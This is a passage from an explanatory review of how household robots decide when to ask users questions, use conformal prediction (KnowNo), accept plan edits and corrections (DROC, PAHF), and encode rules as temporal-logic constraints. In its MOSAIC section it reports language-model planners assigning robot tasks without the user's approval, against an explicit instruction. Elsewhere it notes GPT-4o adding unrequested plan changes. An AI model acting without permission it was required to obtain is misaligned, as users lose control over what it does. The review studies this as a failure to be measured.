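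Questions can also save the user effort. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, had 18 people tidy personal objects while teaching a robot about them through smart glasses. In one round, the participants decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, it asked them questions, either during the tidying or afterwards. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 on average when they decided what to tell it, and below 3 when it asked questions. Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds.

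Questions during the tidying seemed to interrupt people somewhat more than questions afterwards, though the evidence was weak. Asking during the tidying also made it easier for people to remember the details, and 11 of the 18 participants ranked it first. Five preferred to answer afterwards, so the best time to ask may be a personal preference too. The participants were all between 19 and 33 and spent only about an hour in a laboratory, too short to show whether they would still welcome the questions after a month at home.

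## KnowNo: deciding when the robot should ask before acting

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed KnowNo for requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo calculates its threshold for asking from examples, which lets its operator choose a maximum error rate in advance. Wang and colleagues chose APRICOT's threshold by trial, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. KnowNo's limit holds on average over requests like those in the examples, but a particular user may see far more errors.

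### Turning the next step into a multiple-choice question

The language model planner first proposes four different next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth option, shuffles the list and labels the options A to E. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences. A language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long sentence scores low even if it describes a sensible step. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in a simulated test with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79 percent of the time when they used letters.

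KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. The software can phrase this choice as an ordinary question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" If none of the remaining options is right, the user stops the robot.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers and controls how often the set includes the right one. It needs calibration examples, which here are N requests for which somebody has already marked the right option. Each example gets a score:

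score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. If ε is the target error rate, the method takes the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number

This score is called the quantile, q. For a new request, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

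Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the target error rate is 10 percent. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.25. For a new request to put away a mug, the model might assign 0.55 to the cupboard, 0.30 to the place beside the kettle, 0.10 to the table and 0.05 to the dishwasher. The first two options remain, so the robot asks. If the cupboard had 0.85 and nothing else had more than 0.10, the robot would use the cupboard without asking.

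The limit holds if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 examples, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. So it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. In those cases the right option has a probability of at least 0.25 and stays in the set.

KnowNo doesn't need the model's probabilities to be accurate to meet its target. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, but only by asking for help 86 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent with Google's PaLM 2.

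A plan with several steps has more chances to go wrong, so KnowNo scores each calibration plan by its least likely correct step, which makes the error limit apply to the whole plan. If several options are acceptable, KnowNo needs to keep only one of them. In one test, a robot told "Bring me something to drink" chose bottled tea without asking, although a RedBull and a Pepsi were also available. This counted as a success because the researchers had marked all three as acceptable, but a user who wanted the Pepsi would disagree.

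### Tests with and without preferences

Three of the tests involved something like a personal preference. In a simulated test, the robot had to put a block "next to" a bowl, and the user had a particular side in mind. In a real kitchen, some requests mentioned "the drawer" when there were two. In the third and clearest case, a robot arm sorted toy food onto one plate for foods the user liked and another for those they disliked. The prompt listed five liked and five disliked foods out of 28, so the planner often had to guess.

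The table gives the percentages for the two tests on real robots. Simple Set is a baseline that adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. It treats the model's probabilities as accurate. Ren and colleagues adjusted that level so that both methods planned equally well, so the last column is the fair comparison.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
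|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| | Never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen requests (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| | Never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and asked less often than the baseline. However, in sorting trials with only three items each, it still asked a question in almost every trial and at 58 percent of the steps, so the user was making more than half of the decisions. KnowNo also cannot save the answers, so it could ask the user the same questions the next day.

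In the kitchen, the robot completed 76 percent of tasks, short of the 85 percent target, mostly because about one movement in seven failed. The guarantee covers only the plan, not the movements that carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this by predicting the results of several possible movements and adding the option "none of the above". If that option is the only one left, the robot requests a demonstration to improve its movements, since asking what the user wants wouldn't help.

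The researchers invented the tastes in food, and a program chose the intended drawers and sides at random, so none of these preferences belonged to a real user. The tests show that KnowNo can detect many gaps in what the planner knows, but they don't show how well it would handle one household's actual habits.

KnowNo did less well when Ivanova and colleagues independently tested it and two other conformal methods on their AmbiK kitchen instructions, using four older language models. The robot was supposed to ask when the choice depended on the user's preference, but not when common sense was enough. In most set-ups it asked either almost always or almost never, regardless of the kind of instruction. Prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better.

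Ivanova and colleagues also repeated KnowNo's kitchen test with GPT-3.5 and got results similar to the original, with 79 percent success and questions in 80 percent of cases. They suspect the method did well there because the requests were short and uniform. Conformal prediction limits how often the robot rules out the right option, but it doesn't ensure that the robot asks about the right things, since a robot that always asked about every option would also meet the limit.

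### Introspective planning: reasoning before asking

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to target the questions better. They started with 400 example tasks for which people had marked all the valid options. For each task, a language model explained why those options were valid, and the software stored the explanation. When a new request arrives, the software finds the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its own explanation before it assesses the options.

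For instance, a user might ask the robot to put "the tray" in the oven when the counter has a metal tray and a plastic one. The stored explanations can help the model work out that plastic would melt, so the robot doesn't need to ask. If two trays are oven-safe, the request is still ambiguous and the robot should ask which one to use.

Liang and colleagues used this method in two ways. In the direct version, the model lists the valid options. In the conformal version, it gives probabilities, and a threshold calibrated on 400 other examples determines which options remain. The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some of which involved safety hazards. The conformal methods had a target of 85 percent.

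| Method | Right option included | Asked for help | Asked although the request was clear | Overconfident or wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

The explanations greatly reduced unnecessary questions. An overall success rate can mislead users, as the last column shows. KnowNo's 84.5 percent includes all the requests where the user made the final choice, and the robot did much worse when it acted without asking.

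The direct version did best on every measure of error here, although it has no guarantee. It also asked no unnecessary questions, which matters because the first column alone isn't a fair comparison when the conformal methods aimed for only 85 percent. A formal guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily make a robot better at judging when to ask, but without one, nobody can set the error rate in advance.

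Retraining the model to account for the threshold can also reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) does this for robot planners and reports smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines.

Knowing when to ask is different from knowing what the user wants. In their tests of CLIPR, Hyk and Saisubramanian also measured how well introspective planning matched the choices of users with fixed preferences. It was right about 51 percent of the time on kitchen requests, almost the same as a model with no information about the user, and it barely improved on that model in the other two sets of decisions. This makes sense if the stored explanations teach the model which options are valid, rather than which valid option a user prefers.

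### Why an average can hide a badly served user

Coverage is the share of requests for which the right option stays in the set. KnowNo's guarantee applies to average coverage over all the requests it might receive, whoever makes them. If coverage is 95 percent for four-fifths of users and 70 percent for the rest, and everyone makes the same number of requests, the average is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent

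The system meets its 90 percent target, even though one user in five has three times the promised error rate.

The users KnowNo serves badly are likely to be those whose habits differ most from the default plan. In the mug example, the robot used the cupboard without asking when that option had a probability of 0.85 and every other option had 0.10 or less. Someone who keeps the mug beside the kettle gets the wrong plan and isn't asked. The robot will probably make the same mistake the next day, because the same request in the same kitchen produces similar probabilities. If so, its error rate for putting away this user's mug is close to 100 percent.

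In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to put the soda in "the drawer", and KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option. The imagined user did mean the top drawer, so the plan was correct, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the model was biased towards it. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would still have chosen the top one without asking.

The basic guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets one might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give poor coverage. KnowNo allows for this by calibrating to a slightly stricter target. With 400 examples, this gives a 99 percent chance that the collected set meets the original target, though it still doesn't help the user with the unusual kitchen.

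### What it would cost to calibrate for one person

The direct solution is to calculate a separate threshold from each user's own examples. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that conformal prediction is valid when all the data come from the person whose next case is being predicted. Mondrian conformal prediction, a version of the method, calculates a separate threshold for each group, and each user could be treated as a group. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) discusses this version for robot movements, where sliding along a surface can be harder to predict than moving through free space.

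Ren and colleagues imagined a robot collecting calibration examples from its user at home. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single steps (roughly 14 seconds each) and 4 hours for plans with several steps (roughly 36 seconds each). At those rates, 19 examples would take between 4 and 12 minutes, which many people would accept.

A threshold based on so few examples is unreliable. With fewer than nine, the formula for a 10 percent error rate requires a score beyond the largest one available, so every option stays in the set and the robot always asks. With 19, the method works on average, but actual coverage depends a lot on which examples the user gave. Under the standard assumptions, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2, so about one user in 12 would end up with coverage below 80 percent. With 400 examples, coverage typically stays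 within one or two percentage points of 90 percent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates this spread with synthetic data and proposes a correction that gives small datasets a more informative guarantee.

The examples also have to resemble the requests the user will make. A list invented in one sitting may not, so the robot might have to collect examples over several weeks of ordinary use, and start again if the user's habits change.

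A personal threshold doesn't change the probabilities the planner gives to each option, however many examples are used to set it. If the model keeps giving low probabilities to what an unusual user wants, the calibration scores will be high and the threshold will fall. At a threshold of 0.05, all four places for the mug in the first example would remain. This user would get the promised coverage, but only by answering far more questions than a user with common habits. Adding the user's known preferences to the prompt before calibrating, for instance as a TidyBot summary, would probably work better. The right options should then have higher probabilities, and the robot would need to ask fewer questions.

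A personal guarantee is still an average over that person's requests, so the robot could meet it by getting almost every drink right even if it got most of the laundry wrong. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case from limited data.

### Combining one user's examples with other people's

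Recent work in statistics tries to reduce the number of examples needed from each person, though none of it appears to have been applied to household robots. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) deals with data that come in groups, such as pupils in schools, and shows how to make predictions for a group that isn't in the data. A robot company could treat each home as a group and use data from existing customers to calibrate the robot for a new one.

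That method does not use what is already known about the new group. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) add the first few observations from that group. They use half of these to adjust the predictions to the group, and the other half for calibration along with data from other groups. They tested this in simulations and on income data from the American Community Survey. For a robot, a new owner's first dozen answers could supplement hundreds from other homes. But the guarantee still averages over groups, so it allows the same 95 and 70 percent split.

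*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) offers each participant a guarantee and lets them keep their raw data private. The guarantee becomes exact only as the amount of calibration data grows. A bigger problem for personalising robots is that the method assumes participants may have different cases but agree on the right answer to any given case, which fails when their preferences differ. Two homes could have different mugs and shelves, but two people with identical kitchens would have to want the mug in the same place.

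*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adjusts the threshold during use, based on intermittent feedback from a person. This might suit a home better than a long calibration session, because owners could correct the robot when they felt like it. But the threshold would adapt more slowly if the owner rarely gave feedback.

If several people share a robot, calibrating once per household repeats the averaging problem within the home. The person who talks to the robot most will supply most of the examples. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), a proposal for future assistants, warns against treating the most frequently observed user as representative of everyone. It suggests that assistants should distinguish uncertainty about what people want from actual disagreement between them, and let users attach corrections such as "only when I am alone".

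## DROC and plan editing: approving and correcting what the robot does

KnowNo asks the user for help only when the planner is unsure, so a plan that doesn't suit the user can go ahead if the planner is confident. The user could catch such a plan by reading it before the robot starts, or interrupt once the robot does something wrong. DROC, a system for a robot arm, saves what it learns from these interruptions, and in tests it usually needed fewer of them the next time. The difficulty for all such systems is working out what one approval or correction implies about other situations.

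### Editing the plan before the robot moves

Many robots that use language models never show their plans, so the user can only reword the request and try again. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes an interface that lets people view the plan, inspect its steps and edit the details.

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a system in which the robot stays still until the user has accepted the whole plan. The first version of the plan comes from a single video of a person doing the task. Software tracks the person's hand and the objects, and picks out the moments when the hand slows down or changes direction. The positions at those moments become the points the robot's tool should pass through.

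The system stores the plan as a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of nodes that determines what the robot does next. A signal starts at the top and passes through control nodes, which select an action to carry out or a condition to check. Each node then returns success, failure or still running. The trees in this study were sequences of actions without condition checks.

The software makes the tree readable by replacing coordinates with short labels, such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°" for a cup set down on a plate. The user views the tree on a screen and asks for changes by voice. GPT-4o edits the tree, and the new version appears on the screen. The user can then ask for more changes, go back to the previous version or send the plan to the robot.

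Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, used the system to edit a robot's plan for cleaning a tray with a sponge. The original plan covered only the top part of the tray, and they had to extend it to the whole surface. All ten produced a working plan, after an average of 2.4 rounds of editing.

Participants were fully satisfied with the edits for 17 of their 24 requests, partly satisfied with 4, and unsatisfied with 3. GPT-4o sometimes made only some of the requested changes, and sometimes added changes nobody had requested. One participant was only partly satisfied, probably because the plan lacked two positions that the participant had forgotten to mention. After the three unsatisfactory edits, participants restored the earlier version and tried again.

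Changes that nobody asked for can also be useful. In a trial before the main experiment, the robot lifted the sponge off the tray and then pressed down with a force of more than 60 newtons, about the weight of six kilograms. A researcher told GPT-4o only that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge. GPT-4o corrected all the heights and also made the arm less stiff, which reduced the force. Since unrequested changes can be helpful or unwelcome, the user needs to see all of them before approving the plan.

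Users can't always predict the effect of a change by looking at it. When the researcher asked the robot to pour less water, GPT-4o reduced the jug's final tilt from 90 to 60 degrees, and few people would know how much water that leaves in the glass. In a separate test, GPT-4o handled 17 of 20 requests for more or less water correctly. In one failure, it was asked to leave "a little less space in the glass" and poured less water instead of more.

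The experiment shows that people with no programming experience can edit a simple plan. Because the researchers set the goal, it doesn't show whether people can get a plan to match their own preferences. Merlo and colleagues also expect users to find larger behaviour trees harder to understand. FEAST, a robot that feeds people, lets users change a behaviour tree in a similar way.

### Acting without permission

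Approval protects the user only if the robot waits for it. *MOSAIC* (Wang, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a planner failed to wait. The MOSAIC system coordinates two robots that help a person cook, and its planner is supposed to get the user's agreement before assigning either one a task.

They compared two versions of the planner. One used a single long prompt that contained this rule along with all the others. The other used a behaviour tree to split the planner's decisions among several shorter prompts, with separate nodes for confirming a task and assigning it.

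The study used a chat page that simulated the kitchen, without physical robots. Thirteen lab members tried both versions and 20 online participants tried one each, making 46 conversations. To provoke mistakes, Wang and colleagues told everyone to make at least three awkward requests, such as taking over a task or adding one that wasn't in the recipe.

The planner assigned tasks without permission an average of 2.26 times per conversation with the single prompt and 1.22 times with the behaviour tree. When one user asked whether salt and pepper came next, the planner said yes and sent a robot to fetch them. One participant who used the single prompt wrote, "I could definitely see myself blowing my top with the level of disobedience."

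The difference between the versions is only just statistically significant, and the analysis treated each lab member's two conversations as if they came from different people. The awkward requests probably made violations more common than they would be in ordinary use. But even the better version broke the rule more than once per conversation, so an instruction to ask first wasn't enough with the models of the time. The tray-cleaning robot avoids this problem because it starts only when the user sends it the plan, whatever the language model does.

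### What approval proves

When a user approves a plan, the robot could save it as a preference, but people also approve plans that they don't particularly like. Let L_u(p) be the user's loss from plan p, compared with the best feasible plan, and let c be the effort of asking for a change, measured in the same units. A user who understands the plan will tend to approve it whenever

L_u(p) ≤ c

Suppose a plan puts the mugs on the wrong shelf, and the user would spend up to 10 seconds to have them on the right one. If asking for the change takes 20 seconds, the user will approve the plan. If the robot then records the wrong shelf as this user's preference, it could repeat the mistake for months.

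The user also has to predict from a description how well the plan will work. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this in an experiment without robots. In it, 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. Participants chose the plan they expected to help them more, and then received one of the two at random.

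Balepur and colleagues measured which plan helped more by people's accuracy and speed, adjusted for skill. The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0 percent of maths questions and 55.7 percent of trivia questions, when guessing would give 50 percent. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so chance must have influenced which counted as more helpful, and this would pull both figures towards 50. But individuals also did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen.

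In 129 cases, most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the preferred plans had problems that appeared only when people tried to follow them. One used a single web search for a two-part trivia question, which led to an irrelevant page, while the less popular plan split the question into two searches that worked. Other preferred plans used a familiar method. For a basketball problem, most people chose a plan that started with the season's total points, but 30 percent of those who used it got the answer right, compared with everyone who used the other plan, which worked game by game. People also tended to prefer shorter plans.

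Someone who approves a 60-degree tilt for a jug is making a similar prediction, and may be just as bad at it. Choosing where a mug belongs is different, because no outside standard makes the user's choice wrong. Approval is therefore better evidence that a plan has the right objects and places than that it will work. If the user approves the plan and later moves the mug, the move is probably better evidence of where it belongs than the approval was.

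### From a spoken correction to a stored lesson

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system designed for corrections that people make while the robot is working. Users can interrupt at any time and phrase the correction however they like. GPT-4 interprets the correction, applies it and saves what might be useful later.

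In DROC's main example, the user asks the robot to put some scissors in the top drawer, which is closed. The robot has only one arm, and it starts by reaching for the scissors. It won't be able to open the drawer while holding them, so the user says, "You should open the drawer first".

GPT-4 first classifies the remark as being about the plan or the movement. This one is about the plan, so DROC gives GPT-4 the remark, the current skill and the original plan, and GPT-4 writes a new plan that starts with opening the drawer. It also infers that the robot can hold only one object at a time, and adds this to the constraints for future plans.

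The robot then reaches for the drawer but misses the handle. The user corrects the movement by saying, "Move a little bit to the right", and then "a bit more". If GPT-4 were given the whole conversation history, the important parts would be hard to pick out, so DROC first has it identify what each remark depends on. "A bit more" makes sense only if you know the previous movement, so DROC retrieves only that movement.

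GPT-4 also has to work out which direction the user means. Zha and colleagues noticed that people usually give directions relative to the object, so DROC gives GPT-4 the direction the drawer faces. It also scales vague distances such as "a little bit" to the object's size. GPT-4 then writes the code for the movement.

Once the drawer is open, GPT-4 reviews the exchange and saves details that could apply to similar tasks, such as how to grip the handle and how far to pull. DROC stores them under the task's name, along with information about what the object looks like.

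Later, the user asks the robot to open a different drawer. GPT-4 selects the stored tasks with similar descriptions, which may involve several different drawers. The descriptions don't show which grip to use, and a grip that works on a knob may not work on a horizontal handle. DROC therefore uses the vision model DINOv2 to compare an image of the new handle with images of the stored ones, and retrieves the grip for the most similar handle. If the grip works, the user doesn't have to correct anything.

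Knowledge that applies to many tasks, such as the robot's physical limits and the user's preferences, doesn't have to pass this image comparison. In one test, DROC was putting away scissors when it learned that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer. The next task was to clean the table.

This process depends on the user speaking up while the robot is still performing the skill that went wrong. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people react to robot errors in real-world settings. They took 18.8 seconds on average, although times varied widely and a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. By then, the robot may have moved on to another skill, and DROC could apply the remark to the wrong one. People reacted in some way to 98 percent of the errors but volunteered information about what was wrong for only 58 percent.

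In the experiment reported in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, some users didn't realise that the robot had failed, so they sent no feedback. Silence is therefore weak evidence of approval, and so is not moving an object back after the robot has moved it.

### How many corrections DROC needed

Zha and colleagues measured the average number of corrections per task:

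average = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

where J_k is the number of corrections the user made during task k, and N is the number of tasks. They tested DROC on a real robot arm with five tabletop tasks: opening a drawer, putting scissors in one, putting tape in one, hanging a cup on a rack and picking up objects. They did each task three times in a row, changing the objects or their positions each time, and repeated this for six rounds of experiments.

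The main baseline was Code as Policies, an earlier system that uses a language model to write robot code. It treats each correction as a new instruction and saves nothing. On the first attempt, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies. Lessons DROC had already saved may explain part of this advantage, because a version that started with no history did worse. By the third attempt, DROC needed few or no corrections.

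The cup task tested the image comparison. The robot has to turn an upright cup over before hanging it, but not one that is already upside down. DROC had stored lessons for both, from cups of different colours. It did better with the image comparison than without it, because choosing the right lesson meant matching the cup's orientation and ignoring its colour. Lessons also carried over between objects, so corrections made while putting away scissors reduced the number needed for tape.

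To test corrections to the plan, the researchers wrote seven pairs of tasks in which a lesson from the first task should help with the second, and ran each pair three times. The table shows the average number of corrections during the second task. The baseline reused saved plans without drawing lessons from them.

| What the lesson was about | DROC | Reusing saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
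| What the robot can do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only two of the seven pairs involved user preferences. At three runs per pair, an average of 0.5 corrections would mean three corrections in six runs, compared with six for the baseline. This is too little data to show how well DROC learns what a person wants. Three of the paper's authors, who knew how the system worked, acted as the users in the five tabletop tasks. The same person gave all the corrections within a task to keep them consistent.

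The number of corrections has another weakness as a measure of personalisation, because it falls both when the robot improves and when the user gives up. Giving up wouldn't have affected a short test with researchers as users, but it could easily happen in a home.

More recent systems differ in how they retrieve saved corrections. MEMO, the system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), rewords each correction to remove details specific to the current task, then retrieves it by the action and objects involved. ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), gives the language model every saved correction each time it writes code. This ensures that the prompt includes any relevant correction, but the prompt grows with each one saved. The model may also overlook what is in the prompt, as MEMENTO's planners did.

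### When a lesson covers too much

A user who wants the scissors in the white drawer may keep pens on the desk. If DROC generalises from the scissors to all stationery, it will wrongly put the pens in the drawer too. *Decision Context* (2026), which covers corrections to AI agents in general, notes that it is often unclear how broadly a correction applies.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) separates two ways in which an agent can apply a user's correction too widely. The agent's note about the correction may be too broad, so that the agent acts on it in situations where the correction doesn't apply. Or the agent may act on the note in situations that neither the note nor the correction covers.

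If the robot puts the pens in the white drawer because a note says "stationery", the note is too broad, and the user can fix it by changing one word. If the note mentions only scissors and the robot still puts the pens there, the note is correct, so the user would have to notice the mistake from the robot's behaviour. Storing the full conversation prevents notes that are too broad, but the planner can still overgeneralise from what was said.

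DROC and MEMO both remove detail from corrections to make them apply to new tasks, but this can also remove an important condition. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives examples of over-general notes that a language model wrote while doing simulated science tasks. According to one note, changing the state of water in outdoor tasks may require a lighter or another source of fire, but fire does not help if the task is to freeze the water.

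One remedy is to store the condition separately. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) does this for software agents, and tests it with look-alike tasks in which a familiar correction would be wrong. An experiment that removed the stored conditions supported keeping them. Corrections were less useful in unfamiliar surroundings, where the agent succeeded 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent in the original environment. A household robot might have the same problem after its owner moves house.

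The robot could also ask how broadly a correction applies, for example "Just the scissors, or pens and tape too?" This would be less of an interruption than asking at other times, because the user is already paying attention.

### When corrections conflict

Suppose a robot is told on Monday that the mugs go beside the kettle, and on Friday that they go in the cupboard. If the user has changed their mind, the robot should replace the old preference. If the change is because guests are coming on Friday, it should keep both preferences and record that the second applies when there are guests. If someone else in the household gave the second instruction, it should keep a separate preference for each person. The correction may be worded the same way in all three cases.

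*Decision Context* observes that people often correct the same behaviour several times, and that only the final version matters. But it also requires the system to preserve qualifiers, such as "for enterprise clients" in an office. A robot that always followed the latest instruction would handle a change of mind well, but if told to put the mugs in the cupboard while guests were visiting, it would keep doing so after they left. Because a misapplied rule can make an agent perform worse than one with no memory, *Decision Context* recommends leaving behaviour unchanged unless a change is needed.

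DROC can revise the constraints it has saved, but Zha and colleagues didn't test it with users who contradicted themselves or each other.

### When preferences change

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot has learned a preference correctly and the user then changes it. The system, PAHF, keeps short written notes about each user. Before acting, it looks for relevant notes and asks the user to clarify if the request is still ambiguous. If it does the wrong thing, the user can correct it.

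In the PAHF example, Kate asks for a drink. PAHF has no information about her, so it asks what she wants, and she chooses Coke. The next day she says she is sleepy. PAHF brings Coke again, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she wants coffee. PAHF had no reason to ask first, because its notes seemed to show which drink she wanted.

PAHF compares new information with its existing notes. If a note is similar enough, a language model combines the two into a replacement. Otherwise, PAHF adds a new note.

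The main test had 40 simulated users, each played by a language model. The robot had to fetch or put away objects in a home or office by choosing from written options, so the test involved no physical movement. The users had deliberately unusual preferences with many exceptions. Alex, for example, normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy.

The robot first learned each user's preferences, and the researchers tested it on new requests. They then reversed the preferences, so that Alex now wanted an energy drink when drowsy, and let the robot learn again before retesting it. It received no feedback during either test. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with GPT-4o.

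| What the robot could do while learning | Original preferences | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no notes | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Ask before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Receive corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no notes. It confidently followed its outdated notes and rarely asked anything. The robot without notes scored higher after the change than before, perhaps because the reversed preferences happened to be closer to its default choices, such as an energy drink for someone who is drowsy.

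Corrections accounted for most of PAHF's success in this test. Adding questions raised the final scores by only 2.6 points before the change and 0.5 points after it. Questions mainly helped earlier, by reducing the robot's mistakes while it was learning about a user.

Outdated notes weren't always harmful. In a second test, on online shopping, the version that could only ask questions improved from 34.4 to 56.0 percent after the change, compared with 27.0 percent for the version without notes. PAHF again did best, scoring 41.3 percent before the change and 70.3 percent after it.

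PAHF benefited more from feedback when a newer model, GPT-4.1, chose the actions. It scored 82.3 percent on the original household preferences and 78.8 percent after those preferences changed. Without notes, GPT-4.1 scored 32.7 percent on the original preferences, almost the same as GPT-4o.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a robot can't keep up with changing preferences without feedback on its actions. Suppose Kate switches from tea to coffee on a random day during a period of T days. On day t, the probability that she has already switched is t/T. If the robot brings tea, it is wrong with probability t/T, and if it brings coffee, it is wrong with probability 1 − t/T. Even if it makes the safer choice every day, its expected number of mistakes is the sum over all days of

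min(t/T, 1 − t/T)

which comes to about T/4. Over 100 days, the robot would make about 25 mistakes. If Kate corrected it the first time it was wrong, it would make only one.

The proof assumes that the robot asks only when a request seems ambiguous. A robot that checked once a week whether Kate still wanted tea would learn of a change within seven days and ask about 14 questions over the 100 days. Limiting the robot to a single mistake also depends on Kate noticing the wrong drink and saying what she wants instead. The simulated users were built to give this feedback, but the studies of robot errors found that real people sometimes don't notice a mistake or don't explain what went wrong.

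Updating a note can also remove information that is still correct. In one example, a version of the system that learned only from corrections had recorded that a user called Avery liked herbal tea best but preferred iced tea when thirsty. Avery then said that coffee had replaced herbal tea as the favourite. The next time Avery asked for a favourite drink, the information given to the planner included coffee but not iced tea. The language model may have dropped the exception when it rewrote the note, or left it out as irrelevant to the request. If the exception was lost from the note, Avery will have to correct the robot again the next time Avery is thirsty.

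PAHF also has no way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. If Kate says "tea" when she means "coffee", the system may replace a correct note with a wrong one. Liang and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect such conflicts and ask the user about them.

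## Safety Chip and Coloring Between the Lines: rules and preferences as constraints

Systems such as DROC and PAHF save what a user wants as notes for a language model, which may overlook or misapply them. That is tolerable for a note about drinks, but not for a rule such as never putting the metal bowl in the microwave. A rule like this can instead become a constraint, a condition that every plan must satisfy, which ordinary software can enforce whatever plan the language model generates. Safety Chip does this for rules that people state in everyday language. In tests, it prevented every violation as long as an expert had checked its translation of the rules. Coloring Between the Lines, a later system, uses constraints for preferences as well as safety, and learns which of the safe plans a particular user likes.

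### Always, never and until

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, express rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what may happen over time. Its formulas combine simple facts that are either true or false at any moment. For example, is_grabbed(pan) is true while the robot is holding the pan. Safety Chip uses seven kinds of fact, which cover where the robot is, what it is holding or touching, what is open or switched on, and which objects are in or on others. The main operators are:

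- "always A", which means that A is true now and at every later moment
- "never A", which is short for "always not A"
- "eventually A", which means that A is true now or at some later moment
- "A until B", which means that A stays true at least until B becomes true, and that B does become true at some point

The rule about the bowl is easy to translate:

always not is_in(metal bowl, microwave)

"Don't pick up the pan until the stove is off" is harder. The obvious translation is

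(not is_grabbed(pan)) until (not is_switchedon(stove))

This works if the stove is on and the user means only this occasion. As a standing rule it fails, because it stops applying once the stove has been off. If the stove is off when the robot starts work in the morning, the formula is satisfied immediately, and the robot may pick up the pan at lunchtime with the stove on. A standing rule needs a different formula:

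always (if is_switchedon(stove), then not is_grabbed(pan))

"Until" can also create a duty that the user didn't intend. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" becomes an order to put the fish away, because the second part of an "until" formula has to happen eventually. A variant called "weak until" removes this duty. Yang and colleagues use ordinary "until" to illustrate this rule, but "weak until" for similar rules in the prompt that teaches the language model to translate. One example in that prompt also reverses the order, translating "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" into a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B.

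### Checking each action

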